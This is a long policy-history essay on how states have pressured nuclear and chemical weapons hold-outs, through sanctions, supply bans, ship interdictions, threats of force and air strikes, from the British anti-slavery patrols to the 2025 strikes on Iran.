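Singh (1998), India's foreign policy adviser, defended the country's nuclear tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* by pointing to China, Pakistan and the five nuclear powers' failure to disarm. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* found that this view was held well beyond the governing party and that the public strongly wanted recognition. It judged that another Indian government might well have tested sooner or later. No plausible sanction would have outweighed these beliefs and the desire for recognition.

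### India's exemption

Within ten years the United States was asking the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception for India, and the group agreed by consensus on 6 September 2008. The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) permits members to sell nuclear goods to India for civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, although other plants remain closed to inspectors. India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it, bring its export controls into line with the group's, and continue its moratorium on testing. The group "took note" of these steps, which it described as voluntary. The waiver provides for members to consult if India tests again, but not for trade to end automatically.

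Varadarajan (2008) wrote that, for the doubtful governments, the most important addition to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) waiver was a reference to a statement India's foreign minister had made the day before. He attributed the waiver partly to India's growing economy and demand for energy, which had attracted foreign business. Rediff's *PM hails NSG waiver* (2008) reported that Prime Minister Manmohan Singh welcomed the end of "India's long isolation from the nuclear mainstream".

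The pacifist organisation WILPF objected that the deal put no new limit on India's weapons or bomb material and did not ask it to sign the test ban. It also argued that members were breaking their 1995 NPT conference commitment to require full-scope safeguards for new supplies. Critics added that imported uranium would free India's own for bombs. Of the 22 power reactors India had built or was building, it put 14 under safeguards and kept eight out.

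India's exemption can be defended as a trade of supplies for better conduct, since India accepted more inspection than it had in thirty years of supply denial. But the exemption also removed much of the NPT's appeal. The treaty offered states access to foreign reactors and fuel as part of the return for giving up the bomb, and India could now buy both while keeping its weapons. The United States' side agreements under the Basel Convention raise the same problem, though with much less at stake. Pakistan asked for similar terms and did not get them, partly because of Khan's smuggling. India has since applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but China's opposition has kept it out.

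### Israel

Israel built its reactor at Dimona with French help in the late 1950s and 1960s. The United States sent visitors there and pressed for assurances until 1969. That year, according to historians' reconstructions, Richard Nixon and Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare a bomb and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT. Since then, the main penalty has been that supplier states refuse to sell Israel nuclear plants, as they do with every state outside the treaty. Israel sought an exemption in 2007 and failed. It receives $3.8 billion a year in American military aid.

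The General Assembly regularly urges Israel, India and Pakistan to accede to the treaty. In 1981 the Security Council also called on Israel to place its facilities under safeguards, but it attached no penalty. Israel has been treated more gently partly because, under American law, sanctions depend on events such as a test, and Israel has never openly conducted one. The larger reason is alliance politics. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of a book on American policy, the historian Jayita Sarkar asked why the Chinese and Indian tests alarmed Washington so much more than British, French or Israeli weapons did, and whether a North-South division explained it. That pattern supports India's charge of discrimination better than anything in the treaty's text.

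### North Korea

North Korea's case is different because it joined the NPT, in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its accounts, it gave notice of withdrawal but suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day. The other parties have never formally settled whether it left.

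North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council passed resolution 1718 five days later. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT and decided that it must abandon its nuclear weapons and meet the obligations of NPT parties. This order bound North Korea whether or not it was still a party to the treaty, so the question of its membership stopped mattering in practice. India and Pakistan, which had tested eight years earlier, never faced such an order.

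The Council tightened the sanctions after further tests and missile launches, always unanimously.

| Resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries; asset freezes |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Ban on all North Korean arms exports; a panel of experts to report on violations |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Inspection of all cargo to and from the country; limits on mineral exports |
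| 2371 (August 2017) | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Ban on textile exports; limits on oil imports |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Refined oil cut to 500,000 barrels a year; return of North Korean workers abroad |

Early sanctions on North Korea targeted its weapons programme and ruling elite, and later ones targeted the whole economy. South Korea's trade agency estimated that the North's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $240 million in 2018. North Korea still continued the programme, and conducted its sixth and largest nuclear test in September 2017. It raised money by moving coal and oil between ships at sea and by stealing cryptocurrency. UN experts investigated thefts worth about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023.

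On 28 March 2024, Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen Security Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remain law, because repealing them would need a new resolution that the United States could veto, but the Council no longer has independent experts to record violations. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have set up their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate.

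North Korea's constitution has described the country as a nuclear-armed state since 2012, and an amendment in 2023 added its policy of developing nuclear forces. SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads at the start of 2025. By then it also had a defence treaty with Russia and troops fighting on the Russian side. Sanctions made the bomb very expensive for the country, but its government built it anyway. The penalty also starts to shrink once a permanent member of the UN Security Council wants the sanctioned state as an ally.

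### South Africa and the hold-outs that joined

Some nuclear hold-outs later joined the NPT. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and acceded on 10 July 1991. It had faced a mandatory UN arms embargo since 1977, a cut-off of American reactor fuel, and broad economic sanctions over apartheid.

The timing makes nuclear sanctions an unlikely main cause of South Africa's disarmament. South Africa completed its first weapons during the American measures of 1975–82, which Saunders and colleagues' roundtable lists among the notable failures. The government changed course after Cuban troops began leaving Angola, the Soviet threat faded and President F. W. de Klerk decided to end apartheid, by which time the bomb had lost most of its value. Isolation still gave de Klerk a reason to prove the change to the world by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States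 lifted its main economic sanctions on the day South Africa joined, though its conditions for lifting them concerned apartheid.

Argentina and Brazil, which had also refused the NPT, joined it in 1995 and 1998, after returning to civilian rule and agreeing to inspect each other's nuclear plants. *Policy and Place in International Economic Coercion*, drawing on a standard catalogue of sanctions, counts the American measures against both countries in 1978 as largely unsuccessful. It finds some success in South Korea in 1975 and Taiwan in 1976. South Korea had signed the NPT but ratified it only in 1975, when it was seeking foreign reactors and relied on American troops for its defence. This is probably the clearest case of pressure bringing a reluctant state into the treaty.

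### Deterring programmes before they start

Sanctions look weak partly because their successes are hard to see. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that a government that fears sanctions may never start a weapons programme, so nobody imposes them. The governments that go ahead are those that care least about the penalty. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in a roundtable, compared judging sanctions only by the cases in which they were imposed to judging speeding fines only by the drivers who got a ticket.

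Nicholas Miller of Brown University combined a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s by writing them into law. If the threat deters states that depend on the United States, as Miller argues, those states should have become less likely to seek nuclear weapons after that, while independent states should have changed little. The data fit this pattern. Miller counts nearly a dozen countries that started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple in the decades after.

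*Stopping the Bomb* (2018) measured dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. It found that sanctions ended only 3 of 22 nuclear programmes already under way, or about 14%. South Korea and Taiwan were exceptions because they had started before the American threat was credible and had misjudged it. For sanctions of all kinds, the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) cites a success rate of about 30%, though studies define success differently.

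The roundtable's reviewers mostly accepted the central finding but questioned how much of the decline it explains. Julia Macdonald pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at the same time as the American laws, so it is hard to separate the effect of fearing sanctions from the effect of lacking equipment. Fuhrmann suspected the NPT accounts for part of the effect, although Miller's results hold when he controls for membership. Andrew Coe thought the book neglected the Soviet Union, which restrained its own allies. New weapons programmes are also rare, so any statistical estimate rests on few decisions.

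Even if Miller is right, his finding offers little help against the remaining hold-outs. It concerns whether states seek weapons, not whether they join the treaty, and most of the states it describes as deterred were already members. India depended little on the United States, and Washington chose not to use Israel's dependence as leverage. Pakistan did depend on American aid, which the United States cut off in 1979. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan as a base, and in 1981 it offered a $3.2 billion aid package. It stopped most aid again in 1990, when the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could probably already build a bomb.

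Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, argue that American nonproliferation policy is losing its effectiveness. Whether the threat of sanctions works also depends on what a state gets for complying, and Miller (2019) urged governments to make relief prompt and meaningful when a state accepts a deal. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal.

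## Ship seizures and treaties joined under threat

Sanctions and supply bans restrict members' own trade with a state that has not joined. Some governments have gone further and stopped other countries' ships, or threatened to bomb a state until it signed a treaty. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade was the longest and most expensive of these efforts.

### Le Louis

Parliament banned British subjects from the slave trade in 1807. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape 1999) reports that British ships had carried 52% of the trade between 1791 and 1805. American, French, Spanish and other traders took over the business, so the ban would achieve little unless Britain could also stop foreign ships.

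During the Napoleonic Wars the British navy had some legal cover, because a country at war may search neutral ships. Captains took slave ships to a court at Freetown in Sierra Leone. Its chief judge, Robert Thorpe, wanted to treat slave traders as pirates, whom any state may seize. Helfman (2006), in *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone*, records that more than 200 Spanish ships became prizes there. Many owners in Havana learned of a capture only after the appeal deadline had passed. When they petitioned London, an admiralty lawyer advised the government in 1815 that no English court had ever recognised a right to seize Spanish slave ships. Britain paid Portugal £300,000 and Spain £400,000 in compensation, and both countries agreed by treaty to restrict their slave trades.

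In March 1816 the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* caught a French slave ship, *Le Louis*, off West Africa. The French crew killed eight British sailors before surrendering. The Freetown court condemned the ship, and its owners appealed to London. The government's lawyers argued that France had already abolished the trade, and that men who had killed to protect a crime could not ask a court to return their property.

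In December 1817, Sir William Scott ruled for the owners of *Le Louis* in the High Court of Admiralty. He held that all states have an equal right to use the high seas, and that the right to search foreign ships exists only in war. He warned Britain against "a moral crusade of converting other nations by acts of unlawful force". According to the summary at the head of the English law report, an Act of Parliament inconsistent with the law of nations cannot affect foreigners' rights.

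Britain therefore needed consent. Its treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands allowed each side's warships to search the other's merchant ships. Mixed commissions, which were courts with judges from both countries, decided what happened to a captured ship, and its captain and crew went home for trial.

Slave traders responded by changing flags, as the owners of tuna boats did in the 1990s. They often chose the American flag, because the United States refused mutual search until 1862. In 1841 Britain claimed a narrower "right of visit", meant only to check whether a ship was entitled to the flag it flew, but dropped the claim after fierce American opposition. France accepted mutual search in 1831, but French anger at British seizures forced Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845.

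### Portugal and Brazil

In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's agreement. Portugal had promised in 1815 to stop slaving north of the Equator, and had accepted British searches there in 1817, but its flag still protected much of the trade further south. Britain argued that it was enforcing promises Portugal had made and been paid for. In 1842 Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain.

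Brazil had also signed a treaty in 1826, as one condition of British recognition of its independence, in which it agreed to ban the slave trade and treat it as piracy. The clauses allowing British searches were temporary, and in 1845 Brazil gave notice that they had ended. Parliament then relied on the piracy clause, which had no expiry date, to authorise the navy to search Brazilian ships and British courts to condemn them. Brazil replied that it had promised to punish its own subjects, not to let foreigners do so. Brazil's reading seems better, since Scott had already refused to equate slave trading with piracy.

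Portugal and Brazil had therefore both made some commitments. Britain never passed a similar law against the United States, which had promised much less and could have fought back. In 1858 British ships began applying search warrants in Cuban waters, but the British government withdrew them when it feared that the Americans might seize Cuba.

In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and depots on shore, and pursued traders inland. That September Brazil passed a law against the trade and enforced it, unlike its earlier ban of 1831. Slave imports fell from more than 50,000 a year in the late 1840s to about 3,000 in 1851. The timing strongly suggests that the attacks mattered, but Brazil also had its own reasons to end the trade. Its leaders feared slave revolts, many people blamed slave ships for a yellow fever epidemic, and planters were deep in debt to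 slave dealers.

### What the campaign achieved and cost

Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. The patrols by themselves did much less. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on an economics blog, says that they captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Traders shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850, so the navy reached well under a tenth of them. Most of the reduction came when Brazil, and then Cuba in 1867, closed their markets under British pressure. Britain also undermined its own campaign in 1846 by ending the extra duties on foreign sugar, which increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba.

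About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and it cost an estimated 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols accounted for only 0.05% of national income a year. Most of the rest came from Britain's own restraint, including the lost slave trade, falling exports to the West Indies and higher sugar prices. In the terms of the ten-state example, Britain's own restraint cost it far more than enforcing restraint on others. Enforcement also led to war scares with the United States and Spain and years of bad relations with France.

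Britain had little material interest in continuing the campaign, and Kaufmann and Pape attribute its persistence to domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England, the core of the antislavery movement, made up about 21% of voters after 1832. The gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than that, so no government could safely give up the campaign. Few regimes today have such determined and well-placed supporters.

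### Stopping weapons at sea

On 9 December 2002 Spanish and American forces stopped the *So San* in the Arabian Sea. It was carrying 15 Scud missiles from North Korea to Yemen, hidden under bags of cement. The 1982 law of the sea convention allows a warship to board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas in only a few cases, such as suspected piracy, slave trading or lack of nationality. According to Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*, the *So San* flew no flag and its name was obscured, so the boarding was lawful.

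Keeping the cargo was harder to justify. Yemen's government had bought the missiles, and no treaty stopped North Korea from selling them or Yemen from accepting them. Two days later the White House announced it had "no clear authority to seize" the shipment and let the ship go. The American Society of International Law's analysis, *Boarding of North Korean Vessel on the High Seas*, noted that neither the United States nor Spain was at war with a state involved in the shipment. Scott had made the same distinction between war and peace in 1817. His rule has survived even for slave ships, because the 1982 convention lets any warship board a suspected slaver but, unlike with pirates, gives it no general power to seize the ship.

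In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and missiles. According to SIPRI, the initiative grew from 11 states to 102, and its founders presented it as an activity, not an institution. Participants endorse a statement of principles and agree to use powers they already have, such as the power to search ships in their own ports or under their own flags. When they need a foreign ship's cooperation, they ask its flag state.

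The United States also negotiated boarding agreements with countries that register large numbers of foreign-owned ships, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Under the 2004 agreement with Liberia, American officers who suspect a ship ask Liberia for permission to board it, and may presume consent if they receive no answer within two hours. Helfman noted that these agreements did not authorise the boarding state to confiscate weapons. They resemble Britain's search treaties, but communications are faster and there are no mixed commissions.

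The best-known interception of this period also depended on consent. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts that A. Q. Khan's network was sending to Libya. That December Libya announced it would give up its weapons programmes, and it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks. American officials credited the Initiative with the interception, but others described the operation as separate. Libya had also been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months.

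Consent to a search is much easier to get from Liberia than from the hold-out state. If the cargo travels under the hold-out's own flag, or that of a friendly government outside the Initiative, such as China, the flag state can still refuse. The Security Council could remove this obstacle but has mostly chosen not to. Resolution 1874, which tightened sanctions on North Korea in 2009, called for inspections on the high seas with the flag state's consent. A flag state that refused had to direct the ship to a port for inspection. North Korean ships are most exposed to seizure when they enter other countries' waters. Indonesia detained the coal carrier *Wise Honest* in 2018, and the United States took possession of it the following year.

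### Syria joins the Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1968 Syria joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. GPIL's *Germany works to strengthen the international response*, from a Bonn University project on German legal practice, explains that the Protocol did not cover civil wars. Syria had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession as well as use, because it saw its arsenal as a counter to Israel's nuclear weapons. The Convention's ban on chemical trade with non-members had not persuaded it to join.

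On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs around Damascus. GPIL puts the death toll at more than 800, while the American government counted more than 1,400. President Barack Obama announced that he had decided on air strikes and asked Congress to approve them. The British parliament had already voted against taking part, and Congress seemed likely to reject the strikes too. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons and join the Convention, and Syria agreed.

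Syria deposited its accession with the UN on 14 September and asked to apply the Convention at once, a month before it would enter into force for Syria. The same day, Russia and the United States agreed on a framework for removing the weapons. On 27 September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Convention, adopted a destruction schedule. The Security Council unanimously passed resolution 2118 that day, which barred Syria from using, making or keeping chemical weapons and required it to follow the schedule. The Council also decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply, though this would take a further vote.

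Syria became the Convention's 190th party on 14 October 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors checked the declared sites, and Syria disabled its production equipment within weeks. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014 to be destroyed on an American ship and in several other countries. No trade ban or embargo described so far had removed a state's existing arsenal so quickly. Congress might never have supported the threat, but it still worked, probably because Russia pressed for the deal and Assad could carry on the war without the weapons he gave up.

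### What Syria kept back

From 2014 onwards, inspectors found gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration, and in 2023 the OPCW still could not regard it as accurate and complete. Syrian forces also continued to use chemical weapons. In April 2020 OPCW investigators blamed them for three attacks in March 2017, the organisation's first formal finding that a party had broken the ban on use, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In 2021 members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

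The Security Council never imposed the measures it had promised in resolution 2118. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and that November Russia blocked the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW body that had been identifying who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The Council authorized neither the US strike on a Syrian air base in April 2017 nor the strikes by the United States, Britain and France a year later.

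Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors access they had never had. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that Syria had declared 26 locations in 2013 and that the OPCW suspected about 100 more. In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites and more munitions to its declaration, and regained its rights on 9 July, its foreign minister said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

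In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reported that the bombs were empty and that 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open. Russia told the Security Council that it still disputes the findings against Assad's government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported in November that inspectors had found more equipment, probably for making or using chemical weapons.

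The threat of air strikes got Syria to join and give up most of its stockpile, but it did not get the government to make an honest declaration. Syria joined to end a crisis, and once the crisis passed it had much less to fear from cheating. Membership still gave inspectors a standing right to question the declaration, and they did so for eleven years before a government willing to answer came to power.

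### Why nobody called the accession void

Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state concluded it because of a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter's principles. Older law had no such rule, so a treaty signed under threat from a stronger navy was generally valid. Article 52 can also apply when one state is forced to join a treaty that others joined freely, since Article 69 covers cases where a single state's consent is invalid.

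Syria's accession seems to fall under the rule. The planned strikes were not self-defence in any ordinary sense, and the Security Council had not authorised them. Britain argued that states may use force to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, but few governments accept this. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. If the threat was unlawful and Syria joined because of it, the accession was void from the start.

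Syria would almost certainly not have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 without the American threat of force, and it avoided the strikes by signing. The argument that the threat did not procure its accession is therefore weak. Supporters of that argument can point out that the United States threatened to punish a chemical attack, not a refusal to sign, and that Russia proposed membership. They can add that the American and Russian governments did not impose terms on Syria in a treaty of their own. *Benefits of a Legally Non-Binding Agreement* (Hayashi, 2018) shows that the framework between the two governments was not legally binding.

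Syria also never complained. It presented the accession as its own decision, and its ally Russia had arranged the deal. Courts have refused to infer coercion from hints. In 1973 Iceland suggested that it had made a fisheries agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy, and the International Court of Justice would not consider such a serious charge without evidence. But a state's silence cannot fully settle whether a treaty is valid. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that accepts a treaty afterwards can lose the right to challenge it for error or fraud, but not for coercion by force.

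Resolution 2118 is the more convincing explanation. It bound Syria, as a UN member, to give up its chemical weapons and accept inspection, whether or not its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention was valid. A ruling that the accession was void would have changed little before 2024, and no government wanted one. The Security Council had similarly made the dispute over North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT largely irrelevant. But Resolution 2118 did not make the earlier threat of force lawful, and states that threatened a hold-out without the Council's support would have no such resolution to rely on.

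Syria's change of government may have removed the remaining doubt about whether the treaty binds it. The International Law Commission wrote in 1966 that a state freed from coercion may choose to keep a treaty that was forced on it, which amounts to concluding a new one. Without facing a threat of bombing for staying out, Syria's new government has corrected its declaration, invited inspectors in and reclaimed its rights as a member.

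Article 52 does not cover trade bans or other economic pressure. At the Vienna conference, a group of mostly developing countries tried to include economic and political pressure in the article. Western governments feared this would put too many treaties in doubt, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such coercion. When Syria joined the Vienna Convention in 1970, it stated that it read Article 52 as covering every kind of coercion, including economic and psychological, but it did not invoke that reading in 2013.

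## Air strikes on reactors in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid air strikes, but in other cases governments have carried them out. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. All three countries were NPT parties, so the strikes are mainly evidence on whether bombing stops a weapons programme, though the attacks on Iran may lead it to leave the treaty.

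### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq an Osiris-type research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Iraq wanted plutonium, which forms in a reactor's uranium and can fuel a bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, recounts that Iraq first asked for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused and chose the 70-megawatt Osiris design, which makes plutonium far less efficiently. That September Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

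Iraq was a party to the NPT, so the reactor came under safeguards. IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, and French technicians worked at the site permanently.

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, relied on an estimate that Osirak could make about 8 kg of plutonium a year, more than enough for one bomb. His government said the reactor would start within months, and that bombing it once it was running would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. An American physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982 rejected the fallout claim. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services both advised against a raid. Begin also faced an election on 30 June, and feared that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would never order a raid.

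On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which had never operated, in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

### Resolution 487

Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. It argued that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and that the right of self-defence had to be broader in the nuclear age, because a country as small as Israel might not survive a first nuclear attack.

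On 19 June 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 487, which strongly condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter and described it as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and its reactor was under inspection. The resolution recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and held that Iraq was entitled to compensation. It also called on Israel, which had not joined the NPT, to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards.

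The resolution asked Israel to pay compensation and open Dimona to inspectors, and Israel has done neither. The resolution set no penalty because the United States would have vetoed one. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government considered the raid unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, called the raid a grave breach of international law, without that qualification.

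IAEA members suspended technical aid to Israel in 1981 and rejected its delegates' credentials in 1982, and the United States responded by suspending its own participation for several months. According to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a Savage Minds newsletter article, Iran's mission in Vienna raised the episode in June 2026, citing declassified American documents to argue that Washington had threatened the agency's budget to prevent Israel's full suspension.

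### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991. Many American officials credited the raid on Osirak for this, and Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, thanked the pilots. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years. Reiter, a political scientist, disputes this. His case depends first on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. He collected the available estimates, including one from Jeremy Tamsett, whom he considers the raid's ablest defender. The last column below shows how many years Osirak would have needed, at each estimated rate, to make 5 kg of plutonium, about the least that an advanced bomb needs.

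| Source of the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The CIA thought Iraq could make 10 kg of plutonium a year by surrounding the reactor's core with extra uranium, but that the French or the IAEA would probably notice. Reiter calculates that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods. The diversion would also have used up fuel faster than normal research, and France, the only supplier, could have cut Iraq off. From the late 1970s France also wanted to replace the weapons-grade fuel with a new type enriched to only 7%.

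Reiter argues that the raid made Saddam more determined to build a bomb. In September 1981 Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and put him to work secretly on one. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, because inspectors who confirmed that Osirak was destroyed would help hide the new work.

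Tamsett argues that Iraq had to change methods. Without a reactor it turned to enriching uranium, or raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, which proved slow and difficult. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the machine used for enrichment, and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. Reiter accepts these dates but denies that Osirak would have been quicker. He adds that by 1991 Iraq still had not worked out how to build the weapon itself, whichever material it used.

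Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and partly agreed with both sides. She concluded that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower route. Even so, a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons.

The two critics, Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer, disagree about Iraq's nuclear work before the 1981 raid. Reiter describes a programme already under way and dates Saddam's direct order for a bomb to December 1979. That date comes from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom other insiders accused of exaggeration, so Braut-Hegghammer's account may be more reliable. If she is right, the raid did more harm than Reiter claimed.

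Two facts weaken the critics' case a little. First, Reiter relies heavily on inspection, but IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha complex, where Osirak stood, in the 1980s without discovering the secret work in nearby buildings. The contract also gave French technicians access only until 1989. Second, the raid was not the only cause of the programme's growth, since Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 and had reason to want a bomb anyway. The raid probably closed off a route to the bomb, but that route was a poor one and under foreign observation, and Iraq replaced it with an unmonitored one.

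### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province. Syria was bound by its safeguards agreement but had not told the IAEA about the site.

Israel knew more about Syria's intentions in 2007 than it had known about Iraq's in 1981. That spring its intelligence services had obtained photographs taken inside the Syrian building, which showed a gas-graphite reactor much like the one North Korea had used to make plutonium. The prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American agencies were confident that it was a reactor and judged it close to operating, but they had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush declined for that reason.

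Israel did not acknowledge the raid until March 2018. Olmert's government reasoned that Bashar al-Assad was less likely to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. Assad said the bombs had hit an unused military building, and his government quickly demolished the ruins and put up a new structure. North Korea condemned the attack, but most Arab governments kept quiet and the Security Council took no action. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, later criticised Israel for bombing first and the United States for withholding its information until April 2008.

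Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. That June the agency's board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed the referral, and the Council took no action.

In 2024 the IAEA took samples at three other places with suspected links to the reactor and found many uranium particles at one of them. After Assad's fall the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the agency access. The IAEA reported in September 2025 that some of the particles were consistent with an early stage of fuel production, and that the new authorities had no information to explain them.

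No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to rebuild. It had depended on North Korea for the design, and Israel had found its only reactor before it began operating, so the raid left Syria with little to continue. Islamic State overran the area in 2014, which Israeli officials have since cited in defence of the raid. The raid also destroyed evidence. If Israel or the United States had instead told inspectors where to look, the inspectors might have examined an intact, undeclared reactor and exposed Syria's breach four years sooner.

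### Iran, June 2025

By 2025 Iran, also an NPT party, was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% limit in the 2015 nuclear deal that the United States had abandoned. Bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90%, and reaching that level from 60% takes little additional work. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. Iran's 440.9 kg of 60% uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment.

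On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Also on 12 June, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began its attack that day and the inspection never happened.

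The attackers knew a great deal about Iran's uranium, because inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the stock enriched to 60%, but they knew less about Iran's intentions. Israel claimed to have evidence of secret work on weapons. But American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said during the strikes that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

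The Israeli campaign lasted until 24 June and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit three sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain that Israeli bombs could not penetrate. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities untouched. In an early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. The Pentagon soon raised the estimate to between one and two years.

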